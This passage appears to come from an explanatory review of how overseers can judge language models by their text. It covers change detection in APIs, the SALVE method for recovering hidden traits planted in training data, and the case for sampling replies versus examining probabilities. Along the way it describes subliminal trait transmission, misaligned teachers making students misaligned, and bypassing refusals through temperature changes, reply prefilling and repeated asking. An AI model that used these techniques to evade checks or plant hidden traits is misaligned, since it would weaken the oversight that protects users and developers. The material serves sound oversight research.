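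An overseer can get similar sensitivity from text alone by choosing the right prompts. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely. A low temperature magnifies any gap between the two logits. Suppose the tokens are tied, and an update raises one logit by 0.02. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.5%, and detecting the change takes about 80,000 samples from each version. At temperature 0.01, the probability rises to 88%, and ten samples from each are enough. If the logits had differed by 2 before the update, the model would have produced the same token every time at the low temperature, both before and after.

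Such prompts are easy to find. The method sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those whose replies differ. For most commercial endpoints, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The method then detected changes about as well as log-probability methods did, at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only methods. So text can be very sensitive to small changes in probability, but only near a tie between likely tokens. The method also requires control of the temperature, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol no longer allow.

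### Training data that looks clean

Overseeing text also includes screening a model's training data. Filters that remove harmful or suspicious examples don't reliably prevent the model from picking up hidden traits, because number sequences and correct answers to ordinary questions can transmit them. A filter checks examples one at a time, but the trait may consist of thousands of slight preferences, none of which looks unusual.

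*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (September 2026) proposes a method called SALVE, which tries to turn those preferences back into a readable instruction. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps the system prompt fixed and adjusts the weights to fit the data. SALVE keeps the weights fixed and looks for the system prompt $s$ that best fits a dataset $D$ of prompts $x$ and replies $y$:

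$$\min_s\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[-\ln p(y \mid x, s)\big].$$

If the same model wrote the replies under a prompt $s^*$, any other prompt increases the expected loss by the KL divergence between the replies under $s^*$ and the replies under that prompt. So in theory no prompt fits better than the original, but no one can search every possible text.

SALVE first trains a soft prompt, a set of 128 vectors that replace a system prompt's tokens and need not correspond to any words. Because the vectors can vary continuously, gradient descent can fit them to the data. SALVE then prompts the model to write out its system prompt. The output is often generic, such as "You are a helpful assistant", so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it generates 16 possible next sentences for each of four drafts, tests all 64 resulting drafts as system prompts on 256 training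 examples, and keeps the four with the lowest loss.

The main test used number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct teachers that had been told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs per animal.

| System prompt | Loss on new data | Prompts that name the animal | Model names it as its favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| None | 0.523 | – | 4% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
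| LARGO, an earlier method that also uses soft prompts | 0.445 | 17 of 20 | 80% |
| GBDA, a search over strings of tokens | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |

One prompt recovered from the cat data describes an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Seven methods that don't ask the model to describe a soft prompt never produced a prompt that named the animal. Some, including GBDA, found gibberish that fit the data fairly well but hardly changed the model's favourite animal, so a low loss alone is poor evidence that a prompt has captured the trait.

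SALVE also recovered the teachers' preferred animals from number data that barely changed the preferences of two Llama 3 students under standard training. The preference did appear when the researchers added 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt in both training and testing, or trained only the embedding matrix, which converts input tokens into vectors. This fits the finding by Nief and colleagues that students attach the preference to words in the system prompt. A dataset that doesn't change one test student may still be unsafe with a different training method.

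In a more realistic test, the researchers applied logit-linear selection to 740,000 existing preference pairs and picked 25,000 that promote flattery or misalignment. A language model read each recovered prompt and guessed how training on the data would change behaviour. For almost all of the five student models, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that led to the right guess most of the time. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost never led to that guess, which suggests that false alarms are rare.

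Some recovered prompts also contain invented details. One that described flattery included the phrase "very judgmental about carbs". Researchers had deliberately built the hidden traits into all the datasets that had them, and a single prompt may capture only a dataset's most prominent effect. SALVE needs gradients from the model, so an outsider could use it on open models but not through a commercial interface.

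### The case for judging models by their text

Someone could object that most of this effort is misdirected, because a reply that the model never writes can't insult a customer or leak a password. If the concern is harm, the natural measure is how often harmful replies occur. Repeated sampling measures this directly, without a list of refusal phrases or assumptions about what an internal direction means. In Larsen's study, the verdict from a single reply to a harmful prompt usually matched the verdict from 20 replies. Asad and colleagues could often detect deception from text by asking models about their own answers. A provider that monitors its traffic also sees far more prompts than any auditor could invent.

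Readings of the probabilities have been wrong in ways that samples were not. The most probable answer letter often differed from the answer a model wrote, and the probability of "I can't" did not reliably predict refusal. Amplification can turn a one-in-a-billion reply into a common one. Even a fairly accurate test would produce mostly false alarms if real problems are rare. Suppose 1% of models have a hidden trait, and a test flags 90% of those models and 5% of the others. Only about 15% of the flagged models would have the trait, and investigating the rest would take time away from failures that users encounter.

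Much of this objection is right, and sampling should come first for common behaviour on known prompts. But it is a weaker argument against looking at probabilities at all, because it depends on the replies sampled in testing representing everything the model will later write.

### When an unsampled disposition surfaces

The simplest reason that assumption can fail is scale. A one-in-a-million failure has a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 replies, but should occur about 100 times in 100 million. Monitoring might catch all 100, but only after they happen, which is acceptable for a rude reply and much less so for an irreversible action. Also, unlike ordinary users, people who want a forbidden answer can ask 150 times for a reply with a probability of 2%, and they need only one success.

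Changing the decoding settings can bring out unlikely replies without changing the model. Howard and colleagues found that ten samples at temperature 1 are enough to get past some of a model's refusals under greedy decoding. A developer who tests with greedy decoding and releases the model at temperature 1 has therefore tested a different system from the one people will use. Attackers can also bring out unlikely replies if the interface lets them write the first words of the reply, since a model with shallow safety training may continue an opening that it would almost never generate on its own.

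Further training can make a rare reply much more likely. In Goodfire's experiment with OLMo 2 1B, compliance with a hurtful request was too rare to appear in samples early in training but easy to find by the end. A model that isn't trained further wouldn't change this way, but developers often update their models, and companies fine-tune open models for their own purposes.

A model's text can also do damage without containing anything harmful. In experiments by Askin and colleagues, training on a misaligned teacher model's maths solutions made student models more misaligned, though the solutions would not have harmed a person who read them for help with homework. An overseer who counts harmful replies will miss this risk however many samples they draw. The risk matters whenever one model's output becomes another's training data.

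Many unlikely replies will never matter. A reply with a probability of one in a trillion has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in a billion uses. Even a one-in-a-million reply won't matter in practice to a company that runs a fixed model on 10,000 invoices, keeps the decoding settings it tested, lets no outsider write the prompts and trains nothing on the output. That company would probably learn more of use from a few thousand samples on its own invoices than from examining the model's low-probability replies.
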